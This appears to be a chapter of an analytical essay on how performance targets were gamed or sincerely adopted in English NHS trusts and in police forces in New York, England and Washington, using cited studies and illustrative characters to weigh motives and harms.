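The English health department rated trusts from zero to three stars each year. Bevan and Hamblin recount in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (2009) that the ratings covered acute hospitals in 2001, ambulance services from 2002 and every kind of trust from 2003 until the last ratings in 2005. A trust's stars depended on a few key targets, mainly for waiting times, and a longer list of other indicators. Newspapers and television reported the results. If a trust failed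 its key targets, it got no stars, the government publicly named it as failing, and its chief executive might lose the job. Three-star trusts won public praise and more freedom from inspection.

Bevan and Hood (2006) called this regime "targets and terror" in *What's measured is what matters*. According to LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, Bevan had been a director at the Commission for Health Improvement, which regulated NHS quality, and had led its contribution to developing the ratings. Work by his colleagues at the Commission suggested that hospitals and ambulance services were gaming the ratings.

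Bevan and Hamblin think the ratings worked mainly through embarrassment. They describe an experiment in which Hibbard and colleagues ranked 24 hospitals in Wisconsin on deaths and complications, then publicised the ranking through a website, libraries and the local newspaper. Managers at a second group of hospitals received a report privately, and those at a third group received nothing. The publicly ranked hospitals made significantly greater efforts to improve than either other group. Their managers did not expect the ranking to drive patients away, and it didn't, but those with poor results worried about their hospitals' reputations.

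A manager who simply wanted fewer deaths, or who had become attached to the score, should have responded just as strongly to a private report. The extra effort therefore came from a wish to avoid public shame, which is closer to Dan's motive than to Anna's or Carol's. However, the managers had only just received the ranking, and an attachment like Carol's could take years to form.

Scotland had published comparisons of hospital outcomes since 1984, designed not to damage anyone's reputation, and hospital staff rarely used them. In the laboratory, Black and colleagues found that merely giving people a measure could lead them to treat it as the strategy, but their participants had the measure in front of them, whereas Scottish surgeons could ignore the reports. English hospital staff seemed highly engaged with the information behind their star ratings. People have to pay attention to a measure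 before they can adopt it as a goal, but fear of a zero rating would also make them pay attention.

### Shorter waits

The share of A&E patients in England who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004, even though more people were using A&E. Bevan and Hood take these numbers from the National Audit Office, which also found evidence that the shorter stays had made patients more satisfied.

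Since 1996, ambulance services had had a target of reaching 75% of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes. In 1999-2000 some trusts managed only 40%. The target began to count towards trusts' star ratings in 2002-03, and by the end of that year even the worst trust reached nearly 70%.

Waits for planned hospital treatment give the clearest comparison between the four UK countries. At the end of March 2003, England reported almost no patients waiting more than 12 months. In Scotland, 10% of patients on the waiting list had waited that long, compared with 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

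Funding doesn't easily explain England's better performance. The English NHS was receiving large annual increases, but the other three governments also raised their health spending, and LSE reports that funding levels and performance goals stayed broadly similar. The governments differed in how they treated failure. An English chief executive who missed a target risked dismissal, while managers in Wales had the impression that failure would bring extra money. Scotland later held its hospitals more strictly to their targets, and its performance rose to match England's. Ambulance services followed the same pattern. Bevan and Hamblin found that only England met the eight-minute target, and that the other countries missed it by enough that the English rules would have publicly labelled them as failing.

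This is strong evidence that penalties attached to targets shortened waits. It relies on reported figures, which managers afraid for their jobs had a reason to make look better, but patients also reported shorter waits. The share of A&E patients who said they had spent less than four hours there rose from 69% in a survey for 2002/03 to 77% two years later.

But shorter waits do not guarantee good treatment. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the clinical quality of its adult intensive care. Individual services could be dreadful in a three-star trust or excellent in one with zero stars.

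### Where the figures went wrong

The official A&E figure for 2004/05 was 96%, compared with the 77% that patients reported. False records could account for some of the gap, but staff and patients may also have counted from different moments. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. A patient who spent an hour in the ambulance and three and a half in the department would probably report a wait of four and a half hours, while the hospital could truthfully record three and a half. Patients may also misremember, or forget that they moved to another unit before going home.

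Keeping patients outside also ties up ambulances that might be needed elsewhere. Bevan and Hood cite a 2004 case in which, according to a newspaper, people blamed a two-hour ambulance delay for a teenage boy's death.

Ambulance services showed the clearest signs of false recording. The Commission for Health Improvement found evidence in a third of ambulance trusts that someone had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. When a service records its times accurately, the number of calls falls unevenly after the most common response times, with no sudden change at eight minutes. In the corrected records, the number jumped at eight minutes and dropped sharply just afterwards, which strongly implies that calls answered in eight to nine minutes had been recorded as taking less than eight.

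Services also had some say over which calls the target covered. The share they classed as immediately life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%, a much wider range than real differences in illness are likely to explain. The rules were also unclear about when the clock started. Managers could exploit either loophole, but honest managers could also interpret the same vague rule differently.

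The worst documented harm happened in an eye department. A parliamentary committee reported in 2003 that a major hospital had met its waiting-time target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Clinical incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher.

Suppose an eye clinic offers 100 appointments a week, 40 for new patients and 60 for follow-ups, and has 480 new patients in the queue. The last of them will wait 12 weeks. If the clinic gives 20 of its follow-up appointments to new patients, it sees 60 new patients a week and the wait falls to eight weeks. The recorded wait is a third shorter, but it doesn't account for the 20 people each week who miss a check on a disease that may be damaging their sight.

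The British Medical Association's surveys found that hospitals also commonly brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while A&E performance was being measured. Another target required hospitals to find emergency patients a bed within 12 hours, and staff met it by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds. General practitioners had to see patients within 48 hours, and during the 2005 election campaign a voter told Tony Blair, then prime minister, that as a result many people could not book an appointment more than 48 hours ahead.

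Auditors found some mistakes that had nothing to do with gaming. The National Audit Office reported in 2001 that nine trusts had made inappropriate changes to their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some changes looked like deliberate manipulation, but others came from junior staff who were following an established but incorrect procedure and may have had no interest in changing the figures.

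### Saints, triers, gamers and maniacs

Bevan and Hood sort the people and organisations that provide public services into four types:

- Saints may not share all of the government's goals, but they volunteer their own failures. St George's, a London trust, twice drew attention to bad runs of results in its heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the work itself.
- Honest triers broadly share the government's goals. They don't advertise their failures, but they don't disguise them either. Bevan and Hood's example is the Bristol Royal Infirmary, which did not try to conceal the very high death rate in its children's heart surgery unit in the 1990s.
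- Reactive gamers also broadly share the government's goals, but they game the targets when they have a reason and an opportunity. The 48-hour appointments are the example.
- Rational maniacs do not share the goals and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. Harold Shipman, a general practitioner, killed at least 215 of his patients and seemed able to stop whenever he had reason to think he was under suspicion.

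A reactive gamer who falsifies a waiting time may care about patients as much as an honest colleague does, as Dan did in the model. Bevan and Hood's example of an honest trier shows that honesty does not ensure good care, since children died at Bristol under staff whom the official inquiry did not regard as bad or uncaring.

Someone who mistakes the target for the purpose does not obviously fit any of the four types. Ben resembles an honest trier because he falsifies nothing and wants what he thinks the government wants. But Bevan and Hood's definition of gaming includes "hitting the target and missing the point", which Ben does when he moves an unstable patient on time. An inspector who counted such moves would record him as a gamer. Carol is hard to classify for a different reason. Whether she shares the government's goals depends on whether the government wants good care or short waits,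 and ministers talked about both in those years.

Bevan and Hood conclude that a significant minority of organisations gamed their targets, between 7% and 33% in the studies they cite. The upper figure matches the third of ambulance trusts with corrected times. The lower figure matches the Audit Commission's 2002 spot check of 41 trusts, which found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Bevan and Hood write that they "cannot provide any accurate estimate" of how providers divide among the four types. Nobody was systematically auditing the data, so evidence of gaming turned up by chance, in anecdotes or inquiries into other matters.

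These percentages are shares of organisations in which somebody gamed a target, not shares of employees who did. If there were 30 ambulance trusts with 1,000 staff each, and five people in each of ten trusts altered response times, a third of the trusts would have a problem but only 50 of the 30,000 staff, or one in 600, would have altered anything. The real number of staff involved could be far higher, because crews and call handlers may have known what was happening and gone along with it. Neither percentage shows why people did it.

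Bevan and Hood also suspect that targets turn honest triers into gamers. They compare this to Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. Suppose two hospitals both get 88% of their patients through on time, but one reports 95%. The honest hospital loses a star and perhaps its chief executive, which gives the next chief executive a reason to game the figures. In Bentley's chess experiment, people who had changed their choices to suit a boss went on to believe in the measure. If both processes operate in hospitals, a manager could start out honest, learn to game the figures and then come to believe they meant what she had pretended they did.

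The government had its own reasons not to look closely. In the Soviet Union, the officials who supervised factories were often judged by the same output figures as the factories, so they tolerated cheating or even encouraged it. Bevan and Hood raise the suspicion that English ministers did something similar by never asking for a proper audit. A minister who announced that waits had fallen may have fully believed it, much as Stumpf at Wells Fargo took comfort from customer surveys that his own staff had tampered with.

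### What the tricks suggest about motives

Some of these methods are easier than others to reconcile with employees sincerely adopting the target as their goal. Whoever changed an ambulance's arrival time from eight and a half minutes to under eight knew the actual time. That person could not have made Ben's mistake, but could still have shared Erin's attachment to the reported percentage.

Adding staff only while someone is measuring is also evidence against Ben believing that fast care is good care, because that belief would give him the same reason to want them the following month. A hospital might be unable to afford the extra staff all year, but someone who held that belief would presumably use them in the months when patients needed them most, whether or not anyone was measuring.

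Performance that settles just above a target is harder to interpret. Bevan and Hood's figures suggest that ambulance trusts aimed for 75% and not much more. A manager who believed that every fast response was a better response would have kept trying to raise the figure. Dan would stop at 75%, and so might Carol, if she loves meeting targets. But Anna might stop there too, because the money for another ambulance could do more good elsewhere. There were also strong allegations that some trusts had met the target by moving their depots from the countryside into towns. That would raise the percentage but make rural patients wait longer, and it would make a much higher figure difficult to reach.

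In the eye department, people at different levels may have had different motives. The managers who rearranged the appointments may have believed that new patients mattered most because the target covered them, or they may have feared for their jobs. The staff who filled in the incident forms clearly remembered the clinic's purpose. Evidence like those forms should change the mind of a manager like Ben.

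### Mid Staffordshire

The Mid Staffordshire hospital scandal, which a public inquiry reported on in 2013, sounds the most like a case of employees sincerely adopting targets as the goal. In *Targets*, Edwards and Black blame the trust's pursuit of financial objectives and its short-term effort to qualify as a foundation trust, which would give it more independence. Staffing fell to unsafe levels, important quality and safety problems got little attention, and parts of the hospital's caring culture collapsed. Patients, their carers and staff suffered serious harm. Edwards and Black judged that the hospital was "so fixated on financial targets that it had ceased to notice".

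That phrase could describe several kinds of people. A director might have believed, as Ben would, that a hospital with sound finances was a good hospital. She might have wanted foundation status so badly that she avoided asking about the wards. Or her attention might have been so narrow that she spent every meeting on the budget and never thought about the wards. "Ceased to notice" fits this last case best.

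This explanation fits the nurses much less well. A nurse on an understaffed ward can hardly fail to see that patients are going without care, though she may get used to it or be too frightened to complain. If anyone at Mid Staffordshire mistook the financial targets for the hospital's purpose, it was probably someone who saw the accounts more often than the patients. The most revealing evidence would be how directors responded when they first heard about the harm. An inattentive director would be horrified and act on it. One who believed in the figures might at first insist that the complaints must be exceptions, and one who wanted the status would worry about who else had heard.

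Interviews with A&E staff elsewhere in England, by Vezyridis and Timmons and by Kerasidou and Kingori, also do not settle whether staff came to treat the four-hour target as the goal itself. Managers were still enforcing the target at the time, so even staff who seemed to embrace it may have been making the best of something they could not avoid.

### Targets with milder penalties

Gaming also occurred in New Zealand, where managers had less reason to fear dismissal, which suggests that this fear is not its only cause. The country set a six-hour target for emergency department stays, one of a group of national health targets dating from 2007. The government published the results and put strong informal pressure on managers, but it had no formal system of payment by results, and local health boards kept much more independence than English trusts. *Beyond Targets* (Hamblin and Shuker, 2020)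 discusses a study by Tenbensel and colleagues that found widespread gaming in at least four boards. Staff discharged patients to short-stay units that existed only in name, or stopped the clock on people who had been neither admitted nor sent home.

Staff and the public seem to have liked this target more than almost any other on the list, so people may approve of a target and still cheat on it. They had some reason to approve. Hamblin and Shuker accept that waits did improve at first and describe the later gaming as "gilding the lily". They cite a paper by Ardagh (2017) that associates the six-hour target with lower mortality and greater efficiency. This is at least evidence about patients and not only about waiting times, though other improvements in the same years could partly explain the association.

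Hamblin and Shuker also suggest a motive that neither Dan nor Carol has. Front-line staff who think a target is badly chosen may meet it with as little effort as possible, to leave more time for what their patients need. Suppose a patient has been in Anna's department for five hours and fifty-five minutes and will be ready to leave in ten. If Anna records a breach, she must spend half an hour explaining it to a manager. If she stops the clock early, she can spend that half hour with a man who is struggling to breathe. Her record would be false, and it would look the same as Dan's to an auditor, but she would have falsified it for the sake of patient care. Even without a cynical motive, this could do harm, because the manager will never learn that the department needs more staff.

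Since 2012, England has had a target that at least 92% of patients waiting for planned treatment should have waited less than 18 weeks since referral. Edwards and Black report that Quinn, who studied 2015 to 2020, found a spike in the number of trusts right at the 92% threshold. Some patients seem to have gone ahead of others because of the target rather than clinical need.

A patient who has waited 19 weeks counts against a trust's 18-week percentage as much as one who has waited 50. If a surgeon has a free afternoon, she can do two short operations for people at 19 weeks or one long operation for someone at 50. The short operations improve the percentage more because they reduce the number of people waiting over 18 weeks by two instead of one. A trust at 91.9%, just below the 92% target, has a strong reason to prefer them, and a trust comfortably above the target can let its performance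 slip.

Quinn's spike is hard to explain if many managers were like Ben. Managers who believed that shorter waits meant better care would have had little reason to stop at 92%, unless they ran out of surgeons. The spike fits managers who wanted to meet the target, either for its own sake or because of what would happen to them if they failed. Because the spike is in the results of whole trusts, a few people who drew up the operating lists could also have produced it while everyone else kept treating patients in the order that seemed right.

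### Targets and performance in late 2026

The NHS in England still has both standards and currently meets neither. The formal standard for A&E is 95% within four hours, and the planning framework for 2026/27 to 2028/29 also includes an objective of 82%, according to the Nuffield Trust's *A&E waiting times*. NHS Providers' *Activity Tracker* (2026) reports 77.1% for March 2026, just short of that month's 78% aim.

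NHS England's *Busiest summer ever for NHS* (2026) announced in September that A&E departments had seen a record number of patients within four hours. Between June and August, they dealt with 5,462,182 of 7,268,445 patients in that time, or 75.1%. Attendances had risen by 3.4% since the previous summer, so the number of patients seen on time would have risen by as much even if departments had become no faster. Both the record and the percentage are accurate, but a reader who saw only the headline might not guess that 1.8 million patients had stayed longer than four hours.

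Five-hour and fifteen-hour stays also count equally as failures in the four-hour percentage. In *'Immediate' action needed on A&E crisis as 'brutal' winter on the horizon* (Church, 2026), the president of the Royal College of Emergency Medicine says that more than 170,000 people waited over 12 hours in October 2026. The National Audit Office's *NHS A&E performance improvements are smaller and slower than hoped for* reports that the share of patients who wait that long has tripled since before the COVID-19 pandemic. On an average day in May 2026, 2,241 patients were waiting in A&E corridors and another 669 in ward corridors.

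The waiting list for planned treatment stood at 7.3 million in July, and 65.4% of it had waited no more than 18 weeks. The government has promised to restore the 92% standard by July 2029, a pledge examined in the Health Foundation's *Two years down, three to go* (2026). The NHS reached the interim target in its planning guidance in spring, when the share was 65.3%. The Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2026* (2026) judges that performance has stabilised, but that the government's competing demands make the NHS unlikely to achieve any of its goals.

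NHS England now hopes to speed up progress in A&E with stronger accountability and financial incentives, which brings back some of the pressure of the star-rating years. The National Audit Office recommends that NHS England also routinely monitor patients' experience. Managers would then regularly see the kind of evidence that cast doubt on the official 96% figure in 2004/05.

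## What happened in police forces run by crime statistics?

A crime enters the police figures only if somebody in the police writes it down, so officers produce the figures that their managers judge them by. They have more chances to change a crime count than nurses have to change a waiting time, because a hospital's four-hour clock starts when the patient arrives.

### How a report becomes a statistic

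When a woman tells the police that a man pushed her over in the street and took her bag, an officer decides whether to record a crime and, if so, which one. In England, it is robbery if the thief used force and theft otherwise. A supervisor may later reclassify the crime, or cancel the record if new information shows that no crime happened, which British police called "no-criming". If officers find the thief and charge or caution him, the crime counts as solved, or as a "detection". At the end of the month, a local commander has to explain the number of robberies at a review meeting.

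Officers need some discretion along the way, because people do lose bags and report them stolen. At each stage an honest officer and a manipulative one could both lower the count:

| Stage | Honest officer | Manipulative officer |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Has an emergency to deal with and asks her to come to the station tomorrow | Asks her to come to the station in the hope that she won't |
| Decision to record | Thinks she lost the bag | Believes her but writes "lost property" |
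| Classification | Understands her to say that the bag slipped off her shoulder | Rings her until she agrees that it might have slipped |
| Cancellation | Cancels the crime because she found the bag at home | Cancels it because she had been drinking and would make a poor witness |
| Detection | Waits to record a neighbour's report until he has spoken to her | Waits to record it until he has caught somebody |
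| Review meeting | Notices that the same robbery appears twice | Goes through the robberies for any that could pass as something else |

Several of the entries on the right come from the House of Commons Public Administration Committee's *Oral evidence* (2013). In it, Rodger Patrick, a retired chief inspector, said that officers call such methods "cuffing", after the magician who makes things disappear up his sleeve. Another method was to record five or six car break-ins on one street as a single crime. Peter Barron, a former detective chief superintendent in London's Metropolitan Police, said that officers had rung robbery victims back to persuade them that nobody had used violence, and that some victims hung up in disgust.

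These methods are hard to detect afterwards. If the report now says that the bag slipped, an auditor who has only the report will agree that the crime was theft.

Officers also used discretion long before they had targets. *Crime Statistics*, a comment from the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, notes that at least fifty years of research has linked what the police record to how they define their work. An officer who thinks a shove between neighbours is none of his business may not record it, even if he isn't thinking about the figures.

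### CompStat in New York

The New York City Police Department (NYPD) introduced CompStat, short for "compare statistics", in 1994, and many other forces copied it. Analysts map the latest crimes by computer, and senior officers question the commander of each precinct, or police district, about them at regular meetings. The meetings concentrate on index crimes, the serious offences that determine the published crime rate. According to Rutgers' review of *The Crime Numbers Game*, a book critical of the system, managers at these meetings assign credit or blame for the results.

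A CompStat meeting can work much like Anna asking why a patient is still waiting. A commander who learns that burglaries cluster around one station can send officers there. In *Juking the Stats*, Moskos (2010) credits CompStat with a large part in reducing crime, but argues that numbers have ruled the department ever since. A commander whose crime figures are not falling needs another number to show he is doing something.

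By the early 2010s the NYPD was publicising a fall of almost 80% in index crime since 1990. One of its officers, Adrian Schoolcraft, had secretly taped supervisors telling whole shifts not to take a robbery report unless the victim was willing to come back to the station. An internal NYPD investigation later confirmed his allegations.

### What retired officers reported

John Eterno, a former NYPD captain, and Eli Silverman, a professor of criminal justice, first surveyed retired officers, who no longer had to fear the department. They sent anonymous questionnaires to 1,200 retirees ranked captain or higher, in cooperation with the union that had represented most of them. They concluded, The New York Times reported, that commanders in the CompStat years had felt enormous pressure to downgrade index crimes and less pressure to report the statistics honestly. The NYPD disputed the findings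 and the method, and cited other reviews that it said supported its position.

In March 2012, Eterno, Verma and Silverman ran a larger survey, which they describe in *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (2014). They emailed 4,069 retired officers of all ranks and received 1,962 replies, a response rate of 48.2%. They analysed 1,770 of these, after removing people who had retired before 1981 or had not given a usable year. They asked whether respondents had personal knowledge of anyone changing crime reports to make the numbers look better. Respondents also rated several kinds of pressure from management between 1 and 10.

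| Year of retirement | Knew of changed reports | Pressure to reduce index crime | Pressure to downgrade index crime | Pressure to report accurately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1993 | 30.3% | 4.46 | 3.77 | 5.25 |
| 1994–2001 | 34.5% | 5.45 | 4.16 | 5.75 |
| 2002–2012 | 55.5% | 6.36 | 5.63 | 5.28 |

In CompStat's early years, management pressed harder for both lower crime and accurate reports, and knowledge of manipulation rose only slightly. It rose much more later, when the pressure for accuracy had fallen back. Eterno and colleagues suggest that further reductions became harder once crime had already fallen a long way. After adjusting for rank, year of retirement and other factors, each extra point of pressure to downgrade multiplied the odds that a respondent knew of manipulation by 1.36. Someone who rated that pressure at 8 would therefore have about 3.4 times the odds of someone who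 rated it at 4 (1.36⁴).

Some of the rise in the last group may reflect the longer period its members could describe. Survey respondents who retired in or after 1994 were told to describe only what had happened since then, so a 2010 retiree could look back on 16 years, but a 1996 retiree on only two. "Personal knowledge" could also include what a colleague had told them, and people who remember manipulation may remember more pressure because of it. The percentages don't show how many reports were changed, since a whole squad might know about the same one.

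Hospital records also made the researchers suspicious. Emergency-room visits for assault in the city rose from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006, while the police reported a substantial decline.

Defenders of CompStat replied that crime in New York really had fallen, and City Journal accused Eterno and Silverman of promoting the idea that the drop was a mirage. Murders, which are very hard to pass off as anything else, fell by about four fifths between 1990 and 2012. But crime can fall a lot even while the police manipulate the figures heavily. Suppose a city has 1,000 crimes a year and records them all. Crime then falls to 250, but the police record only 200. The official fall is 80% and the true fall is 75%, even though the police are now hiding a fifth of all crime.

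In 2011 Police Commissioner Raymond Kelly appointed three former federal prosecutors to a Crime Reporting Review Committee. The committee examined the department's system for auditing its own reports but did not check the original complaints. In its 2013 report, it called the auditing "robust" and "professional", according to DNAinfo's *NYPD Audit Finds Thousands of Crimes Were Downgraded* (2013). It also recommended a formal outside review of the audits and more accountability for people behind "egregious" errors. Kelly promised to adopt the committee's recommendations, Morganteen (2013) reports.

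The committee noticed that such errors persisted in certain precincts even though supervisors had checked the reports. In a passage that Eterno and colleagues quote, it said supervisors might not have been reviewing reports properly or, "in the worst light", might have been complicit in the downgrading. The committee did not establish which explanation was correct, or what any complicit supervisors wanted.

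### Missing crimes in England and Wales

The British inquiry began when James Patrick, a Metropolitan Police constable, took his concerns to his member of parliament, Bernard Jenkin, who chaired the Commons Public Administration Select Committee. Patrick (no relation to Rodger Patrick) told the committee in 2013 that he had analysed the force's records of rape and other serious sexual offences. He judged that about 80% of the decisions to cancel a record of such a crime were wrong, and estimated that the force was under-recording these offences by 22% to 25%.

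UK Parliament's *Why we can't rely on police recorded crime statistics* (2014) explains that a UK parliamentary committee found strong evidence in its April 2014 report that police under-recorded crime, particularly sexual crimes. The committee blamed targets in particular. Full Fact's *Police crime figures* quotes its conclusion that bad habits had become ingrained, even among senior leaders, and had led to "the subordination of data integrity to target-chasing". Regular outside audits of crime recording had stopped in 2007.

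Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary checked 6,880 reported crimes from all 43 police forces in England and Wales. Its 2014 report, *Crime Recording: Making the Victim Count*, estimated that forces failed to record 19% of the crimes people reported to them, or more than 800,000 a year. The rate was 33% for violence and 26% for sexual offences. Inspectors also reviewed 3,246 decisions to cancel a recorded crime and found that 664 were wrong, including more than 200 about rapes. But forces had correctly classified 96% of the crimes they did record.

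These rates indicate that most of the missing crimes were never recorded. Out of 1,000 reported crimes, forces would record 810 and fail to record 190. They cancelled about 3% of recorded crimes, which would be 25 of the 810, and if a fifth of those decisions were wrong, they would lose about five more crimes. A wrongly cancelled crime leaves a record of the decision, whereas an officer who never records a crime may leave only a call log or a note.

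The committee and the inspectors, HMIC, disagreed about the cause. The committee called the evidence that targets distorted recording incontrovertible. HMIC looked for hard evidence of dishonest manipulation under pressure and found relatively little. Officers and staff made many allegations in its online survey, but nobody came forward with firm proof. HMIC attributed the failures mainly to poor leadership and supervision and to officers who did not know the rules. For example, some officers wrongly believed that recording a crime by a child would make the child a criminal, so they could have left the crime unrecorded out of kindness.

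The low rate of misclassification gives HMIC's view some support, since officers who routinely downgraded robberies to thefts should have produced an error rate above 4%. But inspectors could miss a downgrade if the officer had also changed the account of what happened. Officers who wanted to do less paperwork would also lower the count, whether or not they knew the rules or cared about the target.

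HMIC acknowledged that it had strongly promoted targets in earlier years. It also reported that several forces accepted that "chasing targets as ends in themselves" had distorted their crime recording in the past. This sounds like Merton's displacement of goals, but it describes how forces behaved and doesn't show what their officers valued.

Recording improved afterwards, and the inspectorate later estimated that forces recorded more than 90% of reported crimes. When HMIC inspected Kent's police in 2013, they were failing to record about one crime in ten. The force removed its numerical targets and two years later reported 96% accuracy, according to *The use of targets in policing* (2015), Chief Superintendent Irene Curtis's review for the home secretary. Kent also changed how it appraised staff and began monthly checks of its riskiest records, so it is unclear how much of the improvement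 came from removing the targets.

### Detection targets and easy crimes

Many forces also had targets for the share of crimes they solved:

detection rate = crimes detected ÷ crimes recorded

A police force can raise its detection rate without solving any more burglaries. Suppose it records 1,000 crimes and solves 250, a detection rate of 25%. If it leaves 100 unsolved burglaries off the books, the rate rises to 250 ÷ 900, or 27.8%. It could instead send officers out to look for cannabis. An officer who finds cannabis in someone's pocket discovers the crime and the suspect at the same moment, so 100 such cases would raise the rate to 350 ÷ 1,100, or 31.8%.

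The formula gives a cannabis case the same weight as a rape case, which may take a team of detectives months to investigate. Durham's police calculated that rape made up at most 2.5% of their recorded crime over 18 months but at least half of the harm, judged by the sentences that offences carry. Rodger Patrick told the committee that forces put resources into whatever their targets covered, such as burglary, which left less for work on rape or child protection. He also described "nodding", in which officers drove around with a convicted burglar who, in return for favours, nodded at houses he had supposedly broken into.

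Officers who answered Curtis's survey gave smaller examples. One constable wrote that places on training courses went to people with good figures, so an officer who wanted a place might be thinking about the next cannabis detection while dealing with a victim. A sergeant described searching shoplifters before arresting them, so that each case would also count as a proactive search. Another sergeant said that a local team had to solve 55% of domestic violence cases, and that managers pressed officers to charge or caution people against the victim's wishes.

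In one of these accounts, officers made crimes look more serious to help meet a target. A sergeant's force had a detection target for assaults that caused injury. After officers had solved an assault without injury, they would ask the victim whether there had been any reddening of the skin, so they could move the case into the targeted category. Neither ignorance of the rules nor laziness would explain why they upgraded solved crimes in particular. This is some of the clearest evidence of deliberate manipulation in the British material, though it is one person's account.

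More than 6,000 people completed the survey, but they chose to take part, and Curtis warns that they may not be typical. She was also a known critic of targets.

### The dispute over Washington's figures

A similar argument went national in August 2025, when President Trump took temporary control of the police in Washington, DC. The city's figures showed violent crime falling, but Trump called them false. The police union said supervisors told officers to record crimes as lesser offences, and the department had already put one district commander on leave over allegations about his figures.

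Federal prosecutors in Washington, D.C., examined almost 6,000 police reports and interviewed more than 50 witnesses. In December 2025 the US attorney, Jeanine Pirro, announced that officers had misclassified a significant number of crimes, which made crime look lower than it was, but that this was not a criminal offence. The same month, Republican staff on the House Oversight Committee published a report based on interviews with district commanders. According to the report, the department's leaders put heavy pressure on commanders to lower the figures, and commanders feared being humiliated or transferred.

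Both inquiries came from political opponents of the city's government, when people were using the figures to argue for or against federal control. The commanders' fear is still informative because it closely resembles what New York's retired officers had described more than a decade earlier. As in New York, misclassified reports do not show that the whole fall in crime was false.

### What officers said they wanted

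Most officers who have explained their motives talk about fear or ambition. A New York officer who retired in 2002 told Eterno and colleagues that commanders "lived in mortal fear" of embarrassment at CompStat meetings or of losing their posts, and that the pressure drove "otherwise ethical men" to falsify figures. Another said commanders needed CompStat to keep their positions and get promoted. James Patrick told the Commons committee about cash bonuses for senior officers and personal targets that affected pay. A British superintendent wrote to Curtis about being driven by unrealistic targets to encourage staff to reclassify crimes however they could.

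These people sound like Dan, and they knew what they were doing. Some of the officials around them knew too. James Patrick recalled that analysts from the London mayor's office had laughed about a target to cut crime by 20%, because everyone knew that only more "fudging" could achieve it.

Others disliked their targets. In Curtis's survey, one constable reported resenting the work because of them. A sergeant complained that a system recorded only whether officers had updated victims, so an officer could ring a victim, be horribly rude and still count as compliant. Another constable was with a terrified victim of domestic violence who was about to say what had happened when a colleague called to ask how much longer the visit would take. The victim heard, apologised for wasting police time and said no more. The constable felt that the police had failed the victim for the sake of a response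 target on another call.

Sincere adoption of the metrics as goals is harder to find. One chief inspector told Curtis, "as long as numbers go in the right direction I don't care", and added that if public confidence and satisfaction mattered, they would be at the front of the performance report, not the back. The chief inspector seems to have learned what the job was from the order of the report, much as Ridgway thought employees do. But the remark could also be a sour joke about what superiors really wanted.

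Barron described a similar shift among senior officers. When politicians asked for a 20% reduction in crime, he said, they thought they were asking for 20% fewer victims, but the officers took it to mean "Record 20% fewer crimes". By his account, the officers fully understood the difference. A chief constable who saw only the monthly totals could still have believed that there were fewer victims, much as Stumpf apparently believed the figures from his branches.

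James Patrick thought the practice had gone on so long that a generation of police leaders knew no other way to work. This resembles Merton's account of how careers produce conformity, but promotion could have had the same effect without changing anyone's values. If a force promotes the people with the best figures, and some of them got those figures by gaming, more of its leaders will be people who game the figures. Rodger Patrick made roughly this argument to the committee.

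The criminologist Mike Hough told the committee in a later session of its *Oral evidence* that probably quite a small proportion of officers wilfully broke the recording rules, but that he had no evidence to prove it. The same crime could go missing from the records whether an officer broke a rule on purpose, misunderstood it or made what seemed a fair judgement.

The closest thing to a test came in 2010, when the home secretary abolished the last national police targets. Five years later, Curtis found that most forces had dropped numerical targets for crime, but some managers still set their own. One force said the change had left many people confused about what they were working towards. A constable wrote that local managers would "cling to" targets because they had no other idea of what management involved, and would invent new ones when their superiors forbade the old. Some of those managers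 may have come to value the numbers for their own sake. But much of the old reward for good numbers also remained, because the managers still worked under elected commissioners who could dismiss a chief constable, inspectors who compared forces, and senior officers who had risen on their own figures.

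## Which does more harm, sincere adoption or gaming, and what reduces each?

Sincere adoption tends to outlast gaming. Abolishing a target takes away a gamer's reason to cheat, but a manager who sincerely believes in the numbers can set a new target the next day. However, sincere adopters may be honest and hard-working, while gamers damage records that other people rely on.

When Dan enters a false departure time, a manager can't tell from his figures whether the department needs more beds. Carol moves the patient early and records the time accurately. Her percentage also makes the department look better than it is, but someone who compares her records with what later happened on the wards could work out that she moves people too soon.

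Dan knows that he is cheating, though, and his colleagues may know it too. Adrian Schoolcraft taped his supervisors in New York, and James Patrick went to his member of parliament, because they could see that something was wrong. Ben doesn't think he is doing anything wrong, and a colleague who watches him move a patient after three hours and fifty minutes sees a conscientious nurse meeting the standard.

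Ben also passes his belief on to new nurses. Strategic Finance warns that people who come to believe in a measure may be promoted and then reinforce the view that it is what really matters. Gamers can pass on their habits too. If Dan teaches a trainee to enter the time when a ward accepts a patient instead of the time when the patient leaves, she may innocently keep doing so long after he retires.

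Suppose Dan's gaming does five units of harm a month and Ben's mistakes do two. If the hospital scraps the bonus after a year, Dan's harm stops at 60 units. Ben's reaches 60 after two and a half years and keeps growing. But this assumes that Dan is still cynical when the bonus ends, and Bentley's chess players suggest that some people in his position come to believe in the measure.

### Good metrics and bad ones

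How much harm Ben does each month depends on how far the metric departs from its purpose. Harris and Tayler's *Don't Let Metrics Undermine Your Business* compares two ways of judging a production manager whose company wants to make high-quality products. One is a precise engineering standard, such as ball bearings 10 millimetres across, give or take 0.0001 millimetres. The other is the number of products that customers return.

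Under the engineering standard, Dan does much more harm than Ben. Suppose each runs a factory that makes 10,000 bearings a month, 200 of them the wrong size. Ben believes that a bearing of the right size is a good bearing, so he scraps the 200. He is nearly right, so customers get what they paid for. Dan signs the inspection sheet without measuring anything, so the 200 bad bearings go out recorded as good.

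Now suppose the company counts returns, and only one in ten customers who receive a faulty bearing sends it back. Ben stops inspecting the bearings, sees 20 returns out of 10,000 and concludes that quality is excellent. Dan keeps inspecting but misses a few faults, and he persuades the customers who complain to let him log their returns as repairs. Dan's figures are false, but far fewer of his customers receive a faulty bearing than Ben's do.

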